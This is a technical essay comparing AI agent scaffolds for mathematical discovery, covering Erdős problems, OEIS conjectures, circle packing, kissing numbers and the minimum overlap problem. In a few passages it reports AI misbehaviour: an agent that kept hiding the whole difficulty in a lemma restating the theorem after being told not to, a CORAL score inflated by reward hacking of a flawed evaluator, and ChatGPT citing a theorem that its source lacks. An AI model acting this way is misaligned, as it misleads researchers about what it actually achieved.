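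Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements that volunteers had written in Lean at the time, and it solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

Erdős problem 125 shows how the full agent works. Let A contain the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is.

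The answer is no, because there are gaps in the sums near places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. They add up to 206, and the next possible sum is 243, so there are no sums from 207 to 242. In one run, AlphaProof proved the easier parts of an argument about such gaps but failed on the central lemma. The language model assessed the lemma as too broad and split it up, with one part about finding powers that are close together and another about the gaps near them. AlphaProof then completed the proof.

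### The basic agent catches up

After the main runs, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the basic agent on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved, and it solved all nine. The basic agent got 100 independent attempts at each problem, while the full agent got ten attempts with ten copies each.

The agents differed in cost. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problem 125 and on problem 138, which is about number patterns that no colouring can avoid, but it was roughly half as cost-efficient as the simpler agents on the others. An intermediate version, which could call AlphaProof but had no shared database, saved money on two problems and performed much like the basic agent on the others in the main comparison. The database helped only when many copies of the agent used it. A single copy that drew its starting points from the database did worse than the basic agent, which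 continued its own last attempt.

This is good evidence that evolutionary search can still be worth its cost on hard problems, but weaker evidence that it makes more problems solvable. The test covered only problems that the full agent had already solved, so the basic agent had no chance to solve any of the 344 that the full agent had missed.

Changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the scaffold. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent with either of two smaller Gemini models, it solved none of the nine problems, again with 100 attempts at each. AlphaProof on its own also solved none. The researchers had chosen the full agent for the large run because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they were planning it. Within months, models had improved enough to undermine that reason, and the researchers now expect the full agent's remaining advantage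 to shrink too.

The basic agent still has some scaffolding. Its designers decided it should keep working after a failed session, leave notes for the next one and use Lean after every edit. Its prompt also tells the model never to give up easily, and mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Such encouragement seems reasonable, given that Claude Code stopped early on the 26 circles. The evidence therefore favours a small scaffold over none.

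### What a solution costs when most attempts fail

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of the Erdős runs at a few hundred dollars per problem, plus about $60 for AlphaProof. They do not report separately what the failed attempts cost. If we take "a few hundred" to mean $300 and assume that every attempt cost the same, the full search comes to:

- 353 problems × $300 = $105,900 for the language models
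- 353 problems × $60 = $21,180 for AlphaProof
- $127,080 in total, or $14,120 for each of the nine solutions.

The true figure is probably higher, because a successful run stops once it has a proof, while a failed one could continue for up to 3,000 sessions.

If a simpler agent had solved all nine problems for half the money, it would have saved $1,350 of the $127,080 in language-model fees. Almost all of the money went to problems that the agent never solved. A group that explores a long list of open problems should care most about how many its agent solves and how early the agent gives up on the rest. A comparison limited to solved problems can't show which of the two agents is better at either.

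### The same conjectures with a simpler agent

Adamczewski's study comes closer to answering this, because he gave a simple agent all 492 OEIS conjectures, including those Google DeepMind's full agent had not solved. His agent had a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed its remaining budget. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. The full agent had settled 9%.

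The successful attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $10 on average, close to what Google DeepMind's researchers estimated for theirs. This average also leaves out failures. If all 345 failed attempts used their full $50, the total was $17,250 for failures and $1,470 for successes, or about $127 for each conjecture settled.

Adamczewski sees the result as support for simple scaffolds, but his models were also newer. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed about two and three months later. The comparison is still a reason to hesitate before building an elaborate scaffold, since models a few months newer, running in a very plain agent, found more than three times as many solutions. But it doesn't show what those models would have achieved inside Google DeepMind's evolutionary search.

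The two counts are also not quite equivalent. Google DeepMind's team reviewed all 44 of its solutions by hand and confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original conjectures. Adamczewski did not review his, and faulty statements are often easier to prove. Even so, more than 100 of his 147 solutions would have to rest on faulty statements for the two systems to be level.

His other experiment is a fairer test of extra structure because it kept the models the same. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, he compared the simple agent with a version that could delegate work to other agents, keep a permanent memory and maintain a task list. The more complex version did no better. Giving the agent 476,000 mathematics papers to search did not help either. These additions were general-purpose rather than designed for theorem proving, so the results are weaker evidence about systems like AlphaProof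 Nexus.

The study also gives some evidence against the claim that better models are the main source of progress. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, the newest models he tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled 43–44% of the sample, only a few percentage points more than the previous generation. Across all the models, spending ten times as much raised the success rate by about ten points. At that rate, doubling the budget adds about three points, roughly the same gain as moving to the new generation. At least on these conjectures, most of which have received little attention from mathematicians, buying more attempts can help nearly as much as waiting for a better model.

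### What scaffolding costs and what it saves

The extra model calls are the easiest cost to measure. They made ProofCouncil 27 times as expensive as a single prompt, although a scaffold can also be cheap. EurekAgent averaged under $17 per problem. Building a scaffold also takes engineering work that these figures leave out. Fourteen people developed the UCLA scaffold, but referees accepted no more of its solutions than of those produced with OpenAI's short prompt. A scaffold also adds parts that can fail. ProofCouncil lost a problem to a time limit, and faults corrupted Momus's run.

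The harm from outdated assumptions is harder to measure. Google DeepMind's team spent most of its computing budget on a design whose main justification no longer held by the time the team tested it. The decision was reasonable, since the simple agents had been worse before then. But a team that takes six months to build a scaffold has to predict what models will be bad at in six months, and recent predictions of that kind have not held up well.

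Scaffolding can still save computing and people's time. A scaffold that finds a hard proof for a fifth of the cost is worth having if a group works mainly on hard problems. For informal proofs, a good reviewer agent can save days of expert attention, which is usually worth more than the model calls. For instance, ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 failed, but it included a clear statement that the main result had not been proved. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem essentially equivalent to the one in the question, then deduced the answer from it, but the paper contains no such theorem.

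Very long jobs may also need more organisation than a simple loop provides. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a scaffold for translating whole research papers into Lean, which completed all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of code. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The two systems used different models, and translating a known proof is a different task from finding a new one, so this is only weak evidence that structure matters more as the work gets longer.

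The parts of a scaffold that check the work seem more likely to stay useful than the parts that direct the search. In the best unfinished proofs from a sample of failures, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the agent repeatedly moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. They instructed the agent not to do this, but it continued. Lean still did not accept the result as a proof, and its check does not depend on which model wrote the attempt.

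## Free agents against fixed search with the same model

The four positions differ on how well each approach performs on an equal budget, how general its results are, and how easily people can check them. Performance is the simplest to test, because an evaluator can score a free agent and a fixed search in the same way. But many comparisons don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. Qu and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested CORAL against three evolutionary systems by running all four on Claude Opus 4.6.

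### How CORAL works

A CORAL agent runs for hours in its own copy of the task's code and writes to folders that all the agents share. One folder holds every submitted program, with its score and a description of the change. Another holds notes on what the agents have learned, and a third holds reusable procedures called "skills", often with scripts. Each agent chooses which of these files to read, and the agents rarely communicate in any other way.

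One note comes from a task in which the agents had to minimize the number of cycles a program took on a simulated chip. An agent had cut the count from 1,187 to 1,181 by moving one kind of operation from the chip's busiest unit to a unit with spare capacity. The note explains why this worked, why a similar change one level further on made things worse, and what to try next.

Agents receive CORAL's regular reminders together with their scores from the hidden evaluator. In the most forceful reminder, an agent that has stopped improving is instructed to work out the limits of its current approach, study the best attempts so far, go back to a strong earlier program and try something fundamentally different from there. Agents can add their own reminders and change the timing. They choose their own direction, but the scaffold prompts them to reconsider it.

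### Eleven tasks on Claude Opus 4.6

Six of the tasks were mathematical and five came from computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. The baselines were OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which also revises its own rules for selecting and changing programs when progress stalls. All the systems had the same starting programs and evaluators, and none had internet access. Each baseline ran for three hours or 100 iterations, whichever took longer, and CORAL ran for as long as the shortest baseline run. Qu and colleagues averaged the results over four trials.

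| | Earlier record | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | EvoX | CORAL, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.6359 | 2.6293 | 2.6001 | 2.6320 | 2.6360 |
| Evaluations that improved the best score | – | 7.0% | 19.4% | 27.1% | 100% |
| Evaluations needed to reach the final score | – | 100 | 62 | 48 | 11 |
| Minimum overlap, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.38088 | 0.38188 | 0.38156 | 0.38125 | 0.38089 |
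| Evaluations that improved the best score | – | 9.5% | 15.7% | 27.8% | 36.8% |
| Evaluations needed to reach the final score | – | 84 | 89 | 36 | 19 |

CORAL beat the three baselines on both problems but did not beat the earlier record on minimum overlap. Overall, it had the best score outright on nine of the 11 tasks. It tied with ShinkaEvolve on a problem about spreading 16 points evenly in the plane, and with all three baselines on a task about placing models on graphics processors. Qu and colleagues count eight new records, but at the precision they print, only six of CORAL's scores are better than the old records.

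One of those six records, for circle packing, depends on rounding. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) lists earlier results to nine decimal places. AlphaEvolve's 2.635862756 rounds to the 2.6359 in the table. But ShinkaEvolve's own published result is 2.635982839, and Packomania, a website that collects packing records, has 2.635983085. Both round to 2.6360, so CORAL probably matched a packing that others had already found. Its consistency is more impressive, because all four runs must have come very close to that packing to average 2.6360.

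### Evaluations are a poor measure of effort

The improvement rates and evaluation counts make the difference look larger than it is. A fixed loop can run a program only by sending it to the evaluator, so every failure counts against it. A CORAL agent can test ten versions and submit only the last, and the nine it discards aren't counted.

Submission counts can omit much of an agent's search, as an equation-discovery problem in *AgenticEvolve* shows. The task was to recover a formula for population growth with a regular oscillation. The hard part was finding the frequency. Three agents could run their own experiments and used them to scan many frequencies. Two submitted the right formula on their first try and the third on its second. Agents without experiments had to test frequencies one submission at a time, and the first to succeed did so on its 107th. Counting submissions makes the agents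 with experiments look about a hundred times as efficient, although both groups searched for the frequency by trial and error.

Money is a better measure, but Qu and colleagues report it only for CORAL, where a typical three-hour run on a mathematical problem cost $30 to $60. In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) later paid an average of $23.50 for 100 iterations of EvoX with the same model. If EvoX cost about the same in the original experiment, CORAL spent 1.3 to 2.6 times as much, and the comparison equalised time more closely than spending.

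### Four agents and their notes

Qu and colleagues also tested whether several agents do better than one. On the chip task, which Anthropic published as a take-home assignment, a single agent reached 1,350 cycles and four agents reached 1,103. The previous best known result was 1,363. In the four-agent run, 36% of attempts started from another agent's program, and 17% of these set a new best score, compared with 9% of all attempts.

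Four agents also cost three to four times as much as one over the same period. To allow for this, Qu and colleagues compared the joint runs with the best of four separate single-agent runs, and the joint runs did better on all three tasks tested. This is good evidence for sharing, but the comparison was not quite fair on the chip task. The joint run made 596 evaluations and the single agent made 56, so four separate runs of that length would have made only 224. Runs stopped only after a long period without improvement, so a group that keeps finding small gains also gets more time to search.

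Later experiments gave mixed results on whether agents do better working together. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, ran one agent and four agents on transaction scheduling, five times each. Four agents found good solutions sooner, but there was no clear difference between one and four for the same money. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, had eight agents write code for graphics processors and let them see one another's programs every four hours. Their code ran 4.0% to 12.6% faster than the best from eight isolated agents with the same total budget. Sharing may help more on tasks where agents find improvements they can combine.

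When Qu and colleagues stopped a single CORAL agent from creating notes and skills, its result on the chip task worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601. Its score on transaction scheduling, where higher is better, fell from 4,566 to 4,444. With fixed search, OpenEvolve reached 2,740 cycles on the chip task and EvoX scored 3,984 on transaction scheduling. Notes and skills therefore account for only about a fifth of CORAL's lead on each task.

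### Other researchers rerun the comparison

Virk and colleagues ran CORAL with four agents and a $50 limit against EvoX, again with Claude Opus 4.6. CORAL did better on 11 of 15 tasks, tied on one and did worse on three, including an autocorrelation problem where the difference was tiny. CORAL therefore kept its lead in an independent test, although it had about twice EvoX's budget and often scored below its published results.

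The rerun is also a reason to distrust any single score. Virk and colleagues, who ran each system only once per task, got 2.1064 from EvoX on the 26 circles, whereas Qu and colleagues had reported an average of 2.6320 for the same system with the same model. Two runs of EvoX can evidently differ by far more than EvoX and CORAL did in the original table.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a contrary result on the chip task. They gave every system the newer Claude Opus 5 at a low reasoning setting and compared the systems at equal spending. At $100, EvoX had reached 1,098 cycles, CORAL 1,148 and OpenEvolve 1,174. OpenEvolve was therefore only slightly behind CORAL, whereas in Qu and colleagues' experiment it had needed about twice as many cycles as a single CORAL agent. Because these were single runs under different settings, they suggest at most that a stronger model helped the fixed search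 catch up, the opposite of what Chung and Du's argument for open environments implies. CORAL beat both EvoX and OpenEvolve on each of five programming contests, also at equal spending.

A different free agent, Farahbakhsh and colleagues' AgentDiscover, got the best result on the chip task, reaching 960 cycles for $100. Its agent keeps past attempts in a database, decides which ones to look up, and restarts with an empty context when it gets stuck or its history becomes expensive to reread. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran it with Claude Opus 4.6 on Qu and colleagues' 11 tasks, it matched or beat every system in the original comparison. Its minimum overlap bound of 0.38077 is lower than the one Liu and colleagues had reached with Claude Code.

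They found that the original evaluator for the signal-processing task allowed reward hacking. After they corrected it, CORAL's score fell from 0.8229 to 0.7790, but it still beat the three evolutionary systems, the best of which scored 0.7635.

AgentDiscover's agents can also choose to search by a fixed rule. The database makes it easy to request the best program for each idea, which is essentially the selection rule that designers build into MAP-Elites. The agent made this request in three of the eight sessions that Farahbakhsh and colleagues examined. A free agent can use a fixed rule when it seems helpful and drop it later, so its real advantage may be that it can change rules.

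### How strong were the fixed searches?

Beating OpenEvolve is weak evidence that free agents outperform fixed search in general. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) separated evolutionary systems into their components and tested 30 fixed search methods with equal numbers of model calls. None was reliably best across four models and three mathematical problems, but versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler methods, the simplest of which always modifies the best program found so far. The models were small by current standards, so the ranking may differ for Claude Opus 4.6, but a fair test of free agents should still compare them with a stronger fixed method than OpenEvolve.

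The baselines can also do better than they did in Qu and colleagues' experiment. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve on the 26 circles with older Gemini models and a $20 budget. It reached 2.63598, whereas it averaged 2.6001 with Claude Opus 4.6 in the CORAL comparison. Even a method that shows the model a random set of earlier working programs, without selecting them by score, reached 2.63590.

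Some of this variation comes from the wording of the task. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score, a suggestion to place circles at the corners and a recommendation to use SLSQP. Gideoni and colleagues got the best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description. A few sentences of advice can therefore change the result as much as a different search method can. Qu and colleagues gave all their systems the same starting programs and evaluators, but CORAL's instructions also contain a lot of advice about how to do research.

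### Freedom or tools?

Unlike a fixed search, CORAL's agents can choose which earlier work to build on, run code, repair mistakes, test ideas privately and make many model calls before each submission. Any of these differences could explain their better scores. Qu and colleagues found that attempts with private testing improved more often than average, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of letting agents choose which earlier attempts to inspect.

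Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, kept the fixed selection and added the tools. Their system, Vesper, uses a fixed rule to pick the parent program, which a coding agent then improves in a session of up to an hour. On the 26-circle problem, with the same model and 40 million tokens each, Vesper scored 2.63599 and OpenEvolve 2.54142. Vesper produced 452 programs and OpenEvolve 1,510, so Vesper used more than three times as many tokens per program.

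These are the best scores from only two runs per system, and Vesper's tokens cost more. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore ran OpenEvolve with the same budget Vesper had used, about $392. It still reached only 2.502, although in this check it ran on the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 and Vesper ran on the coding version. A large gain is evidently possible without letting the agent choose its starting point. Letting Vesper's agents search the records of earlier attempts brought no clear benefit.

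*AgenticEvolve* comes closest to testing the opposite case, in which agents have the choice but not the tools. Its agents keep one long conversation through the whole search and can continue from any earlier program. It compares two versions that differ only in whether the agents can also write and run up to ten experiments before each submission.

The tests covered two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop, with three models and five runs for each combination. The agents without experiments did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve on either task with any model. The agents with experiments had the best average in all six pairings of task and model. In bin packing with the DeepSeek model, they used 3.42% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.54% more for the agents without experiments and 5.74% more for OpenEvolve.

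One agent used experiments to design its first submission. It generated 400 test sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space lay in bins with too little room left for any item. It then estimated how much of each possible gap would eventually go to waste, and wrote a rule that avoids leaving the gaps with the most expected waste. OpenEvolve's model could have proposed the same rule, but it could not measure the waste before submitting.

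More thinking alone doesn't seem to have the same effect. In OpenEvolve, DeepSeek wrote 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request, mostly reasoning, while the agents with experiments wrote about 1,000. OpenEvolve cost nearly three times as much as those agents in bin packing and did worse. With the other two models, the agents cost more than OpenEvolve over a full run. At equal cost, they beat it with one of those models and did about as well as it did with the other.

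| | The model can't run code between submissions | The model can run code between submissions |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule picks the parent program | OpenEvolve | Vesper: much better than OpenEvolve on the 26 circles |
| The agent picks what to build on | *AgenticEvolve* without experiments: about level with OpenEvolve | *AgenticEvolve* with experiments: better than both |

Together, these results suggest that being able to run code matters more than choosing a direction. But they come from different tasks and models, and five runs can't rule out a modest benefit from choice. Choice may also help only once an agent can test what it has chosen. None of the experiments compares Vesper's arrangement with a free agent that has the same tools.

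In a small test by Virk and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose which earlier program each new agent would start from and had no other influence. The agents ran on MiniMax M2.5, a weaker model. On four of five tasks, this setup beat the best of five fixed schedules, which set how many agents work in parallel and for how many rounds. On circle packing it scored 2.294, against 2.244 for the best fixed schedule. Choosing well seems to help somewhat, but a stronger model made the choices, and agents on the fixed schedules could already browse one another's work.

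AVO's results make it harder to credit the agents' freedom for their success. Chen and colleagues' coding agent wrote graphics-processor code that was about 31% faster than the best evolutionary baseline's in the same time. They don't name the model behind the baselines in that comparison, so it may not be a same-model test. In a separate experiment, they switched off the mechanism that notices when the agent is stuck and suggests new directions. The agent's code then took 34.57 microseconds on one task, up from 18.39. Removing its library of technical documents raised the time only to 18.84, so the scaffold's redirection of the agent mattered far more on that task than the extra information. CORAL has a similar reminder, but Qu and colleagues did not test the system without it.

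### The result with a weaker model

Qu and colleagues also ran CORAL with MiniMax M2.5. A single agent scored 2.3531 on the 26 circles, and four agents scored 2.5391. Both scores are below those of all three fixed searches in the main experiment, which used Claude Opus 4.6. The MiniMax tests included no fixed search, so they don't show whether a weaker model does better as a free agent or in a fixed search. They also used a different coding program from the main experiment, which could account for some of the drop.

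This is a significant omission, because advocates of free agents expect freedom to help more as models improve. If they are right, a fixed search might win with MiniMax M2.5 and lose with Claude Opus 4.6. Testing both methods with both models would have shown whether this happens. A coding agent on a cheap model doesn't necessarily do badly. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1-codex-mini scored 2.63586 inside Vesper's fixed loop for $42, while OpenEvolve scored 2.48092 with the same model.

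### An experiment that would separate the factors

A better experiment would fill all four cells of the table above using the same model, problems, coding agent, task description and reminders. In two versions, the agent would choose which earlier programs and notes to read. In the other two, a fixed rule would choose them, and the agent would have to start from the program it received. Only one version in each pair would let the agent run code between submissions.

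The budget should cover all model calls and processor time, including private tests, so that no system gets uncounted attempts. The fixed rule should be strong, such as always continuing from the best program, and ideally the researchers would try several rules. They should also include a version of the agent that starts from earlier programs picked at random. If agents that choose their own starting programs do no better than this version, their choices contribute little. Before the comparison, the researchers should audit the evaluators for loopholes, and they should include some new problems whose best answers are not in the models' training data.

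Each version needs far more than one run. Running the four main versions 20 times on each of six mathematical problems would take 480 runs. At $45 per run, the middle of Qu and colleagues' range, this would cost $21,600. Repeating the runs with a weaker model would show whether freedom becomes more useful as models improve.

If running code raises scores by the same amount whether the agents or a fixed procedure picks the starting program, the tools explain CORAL's advantage. If agents with the same tools do clearly better when they also choose which program to build on, that freedom itself helps. Such a result would be evidence only about problems with a score, where the agents decide how to search but not what to look for.

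## Proofs and generalisations that nobody asked for

Advocates of free agents also expect an agent that chooses its own direction to sometimes produce a theorem or general rule that its evaluator would never have rewarded. Comparing scores cannot test this claim. Wesley's study of the Station is the best place to look for examples, because its agents had construction problems to solve and produced theorems as well.

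An extra theorem is weak evidence for free exploration if the task statement called for it, or if the agents needed it to find a better construction. It helps to grade the results:

- a requested result is one that the task statement asked for
- a by-product is something nobody asked for that helped with the assigned task
- an unrequested result does nothing for the assigned task.

网易's *当AI研究员开始自己“下班摸鱼”，数学界发生了什么* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, describes some of the instructions the agents received. Each problem had its own copy of the Station, which ran for about one to two weeks.

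### An infinite family on request

AlphaEvolve scored its Kakeya sets on particular primes, and people then used Deep Think and AlphaProof to prove a general result. The Station paper, as quoted by NetEase (网易), calls this a "task-specific, researcher-assisted pipeline".

The Station's agents started from a different instruction. The researchers told them that the listed primes were only test cases and that the real goal was a construction for infinitely many primes. The agents found AlphaEvolve's infinite family again without human help. They then proved a new one for primes that leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4, written p ≡ 3 (mod 4), which the earlier family had not covered. For each of these primes, there is a Kakeya set with

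(2p³ + 7p² + 3)/8

points. 网易 prints the formula without its exponents, but 3 and 2 are the ones that fit. A Kakeya set in three dimensions contains at least a quarter of the p³ points, and with 7p in place of 7p² the result would not be a whole number for p = 7.

For p = 7, the formula gives (686 + 343 + 3)/8 = 129 points out of 343. The classical construction needs (p − 3)/4 more, which is one point here, for a total of 130.

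The saving is small because the standard construction is already close to the minimum size. At every height t other than 0, it uses the points (x, y, t) for which x + t² and y + t² are both squares modulo p. These include all but one point of a line in each direction (a, b, 1). On the line x = a²/4 + at, y = b²/4 + bt, for example, x + t² is (a/2 + t)² and y + t² is (b/2 + t)². The layer at height 0 supplies the missing point of each line and the lines in horizontal directions. About half of all remainders are squares, so the whole set has about a quarter of the points in the space, and no Kakeya set can have less than a quarter. New constructions can therefore reduce only the lower-order terms in the set's size. For p = 103, the agents' family saves 25 points out of 282,490.

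The theorem still covers infinitely many primes, and the agents proved it themselves, but the researchers had asked for such a result. The Station differed from AlphaEvolve both in how much freedom it gave its agents and in what the researchers told them to find, so the new family can't show which difference mattered. 网易 thinks the instruction is the likelier explanation, arguing that AlphaEvolve's model was capable enough but its task left it no room to look for a general rule. A short hint had already made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets.

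The contrast is also less sharp than it looks. AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode gave it part of the same instruction, but it could not prove that a program worked for every prime. The Station's agents could move from a pattern to a proof by themselves, whereas people had to transfer AlphaEvolve's patterns from one system to the next. A designer could automate those transfers without using free-ranging agents.

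### From 582 spheres to 594

The record for the kissing number in eleven dimensions stood at 582 for roughly 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in a 2022 preprint, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe what happened when EinsteinArena set the target at 594. An arrangement was valid only if its overlap penalty was exactly zero, as in AlphaEvolve's version of the problem.

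1. An agent called CHRONOS made small improvements to early arrangements that were far from valid.
2. Another agent, Gradient, found a different geometry with a penalty of about 0.156. Several agents polished it for a long time without getting much further.
3. The agent alpha_omega_agents jumped to a new geometry with a penalty of 0.0119.
4. These agents and a newcomer, KawaiiCorgi, kept that geometry and reduced the penalty by many orders of magnitude.
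5. KawaiiCorgi brought it to zero.

KawaiiCorgi replaced the official score with a sum of squares that a standard routine can minimise quickly, which reduced the loss from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then found that the dot products between sphere centres were almost all very close to whole numbers. It made them exact, which turned the approximate arrangement into a provably valid one.

The agents had to find an exact structure behind hundreds of decimal coordinates to improve their score, because no amount of polishing would have made the penalty exactly zero. The structure is therefore a useful by-product of pursuing the score, although finding it looks like curiosity. This wasn't an isolated case, since agents tried to interpret an arrangement geometrically in 34% of the forum posts on this problem, more than on any other topic. Agents on a leaderboard evidently look for explanations when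 finding one is the way to a better score.

The step from 594 to 604 was not spontaneous, because Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the result after the platform's participants had reached 594. The same method produced arrangements of up to 600 spheres fairly easily. An agent then compared the arrangements for 594 to 600 spheres and found that they had 496 centres in common, which became the starting point for 604.

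### Why one lattice stops at 582

The Station's agents approached the same target through theory. Their experiments usually had a limit of 15 to 30 minutes, and NetEase suggests that this pushed them to think about structure instead of running long searches. Before looking for a new arrangement, the agents proved that a classical way of building one could not exceed 582.

The classical way takes all the sphere centres from a lattice called D₁₁. Its points have eleven whole-number coordinates that add up to an even number. If every centre is at distance 2 from the origin, two spheres avoid overlapping when the dot product of their centres is at most 2. Only two kinds of lattice point lie at the right distance:

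- 22 points with a single coordinate of 2 or −2
- points with four coordinates of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.

All 22 points of the first kind are compatible with each other and with every point of the second kind, so it remains to find how many points of the second kind one can use. If two of these have no opposite signs, their dot product is the number of non-zero positions they share, so they may share at most two. The largest collection of four-position sets that meets this condition in eleven coordinates has 35 members.

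The agents proved that choosing signs multiplies the maximum number of points by exactly 16. A short averaging argument gives the upper limit. For any choice of one sign for each of the eleven coordinates, at most 35 points have signs that agree with it, by the rule above. Each point has four signs to match, so it agrees with one in 16 of the possible choices. The arrangement therefore has at most 16 × 35 = 560 points of this kind. Adding the other 22 gives a limit of 582, which the old record had already reached.

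No one who sets the task of finding more spheres asks for such a theorem. But it was clearly useful, because it meant that anyone hoping to beat 593 had to leave the lattice. It is the best by-product in the study, and it may also have been new. According to 网易, the agents found it nearly a month before an independent paper from June 2026 that contains a partly overlapping theorem.

### The 496 + 108 construction

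The Station's agents kept a core of 496 points with whole-number coordinates and looked for 54 compatible lines through the origin. Each line supplies two opposite points, so the lines add 108 points, for a total of 604. The agents eventually reduced the result to explicit rules that let anyone rebuild it without a computer search.

Bianchi and colleagues give the rules for EinsteinArena's version, which has the same two parts. The core contains 16 points with a single coordinate of ±2 among the first eight, and 480 points from 30 sets of four positions, each with all 16 choices of sign. Compared with the best arrangement inside the lattice, this core omits 86 points to make room for 108 others.

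The extra points use a rotated frame in the last three coordinates:

u₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3, u₂ = (2, −2, −1)/3, u₃ = (1, 2, −2)/3

These three directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The first eight coordinates form four fixed pairs. Of the extra points, 96 have ±1 in both coordinates of one pair and ±√2 times one of the u's in the last three coordinates. Their squared length is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so they are at the required distance of 2 from the origin. The other 12 are combinations √2(±uᵢ ± uⱼ).

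The rotation makes the two parts fit. Some core points have one of their four non-zero coordinates among the last three and at most one in any pair. Their dot product with any of the 96 extra points is at most 1 + √2 × 2/3, or about 1.94, just under the limit of 2. With an unrotated frame, it could reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the spheres would overlap.

AlphaEvolve's arrangement proves that 593 spheres fit, but it is much harder to learn from and offers little help in fitting 594. 网易 describes its coordinates as large whole numbers and its vectors as unequal in length, and reports that the Station paper found no compact algebraic description of it.

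### Which arrangements are new

Wesley's agents found three exact arrangements of 604 spheres, none of which can be rotated or reflected into another. One matches EinsteinArena's, and as far as the researchers can tell, the other two were new. The record required only one arrangement, so the extra two are another by-product. Mathematicians who want to know why 604 works can now compare all three.

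It is less clear who reached 604 first. 网易 says that EinsteinArena published its arrangement later and calls the match an independent rediscovery, but Together AI announced its 604 spheres in April 2026. According to 网易, the Station's agents found their 604 spheres only after proving their lattice theorem. If they proved it less than a month before a paper from June, they did so around May, when the number was already public. The number alone could not have given them the two new arrangements, but knowing that 604 was possible would have been a valuable hint if it reached them.

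Like the Station, an autonomous system called Qiushi Engine has produced results with explicit structure. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* reports its 19 new lower bounds for dimensions between 25 and 55, including one of 197,580 spheres in 25 dimensions. The system's methods include moving whole layers of touching spheres together and replacing one code with another inside a larger arrangement. Each final result is an explicit argument plus a finite check. Several kinds of agent system can evidently produce results that people can read, at least on a problem where readable structure leads to more spheres.

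### A lower bound in place of an upper bound

The researchers asked the Station's agents to improve the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The agents proved a better lower bound instead, which Wesley calls a substantial improvement.

An upper bound needs only one good step function, which an evaluator can score, but a lower bound needs a proof because it is a statement about all possible functions.

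The simplest lower bound is an example of such a proof. If the numbers 1 to 2n are split into two sets of n, there are n² ways to take one number from each. Their differences lie between −(2n − 1) and 2n − 1 and are never zero, so only 4n − 2 values are possible. Some difference must therefore occur at least n²/(4n − 2) times, which is more than n/4. This argument covers every split without checking any individually, so it proves that the constant is at least 0.25.

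Better arguments had raised the published lower bound to 0.37912 before the Station study, as 网易 reports, while the best upper bound was 0.380868. The gap of about 0.0017 was roughly 350 times as large as the improvement by EinsteinArena's agents, which had lowered the upper bound from 0.380876 to 0.380871. Many AI systems were competing to make such small improvements to the upper bound. An agent free to switch to the lower bound could work where there was more left to gain.

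This is the clearest example of an unrequested result in the study. The theorem about 582 spheres helped the agents search for 604, but raising the lower bound can't produce a better step function. The evaluator would have given the proof no credit. At most, the agents could have used it to see how much room for improvement remained. A loop that keeps only programs with better upper bounds would have provided no reason to attempt the proof and no place to store it.

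This is still only one result. The lower bound concerns the same constant as the assigned task, so the agents reversed an existing question and did not have to invent a new one. The Station's designers also encouraged such work, so the agents' freedom and the prompts they received on their "holidays" are both possible causes. The dialogues Wesley released might show which came first.

AI had also worked on the lower bound when people asked it to. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (June 2026) reports computer-certified lower bounds for the same problem. A convex relaxation is an easier version of a minimisation problem whose best value can't be higher than the original's, so solving it yields a lower bound. The method divides the possible functions into cases and bounds each case separately. In 12 of these cases the bounds range from 0.381533 to 0.461948, all above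 the known upper bound, so the best function can't belong to any of those cases. A directed project can therefore do the same kind of mathematics, but the Station's agents decided to try it without direction.

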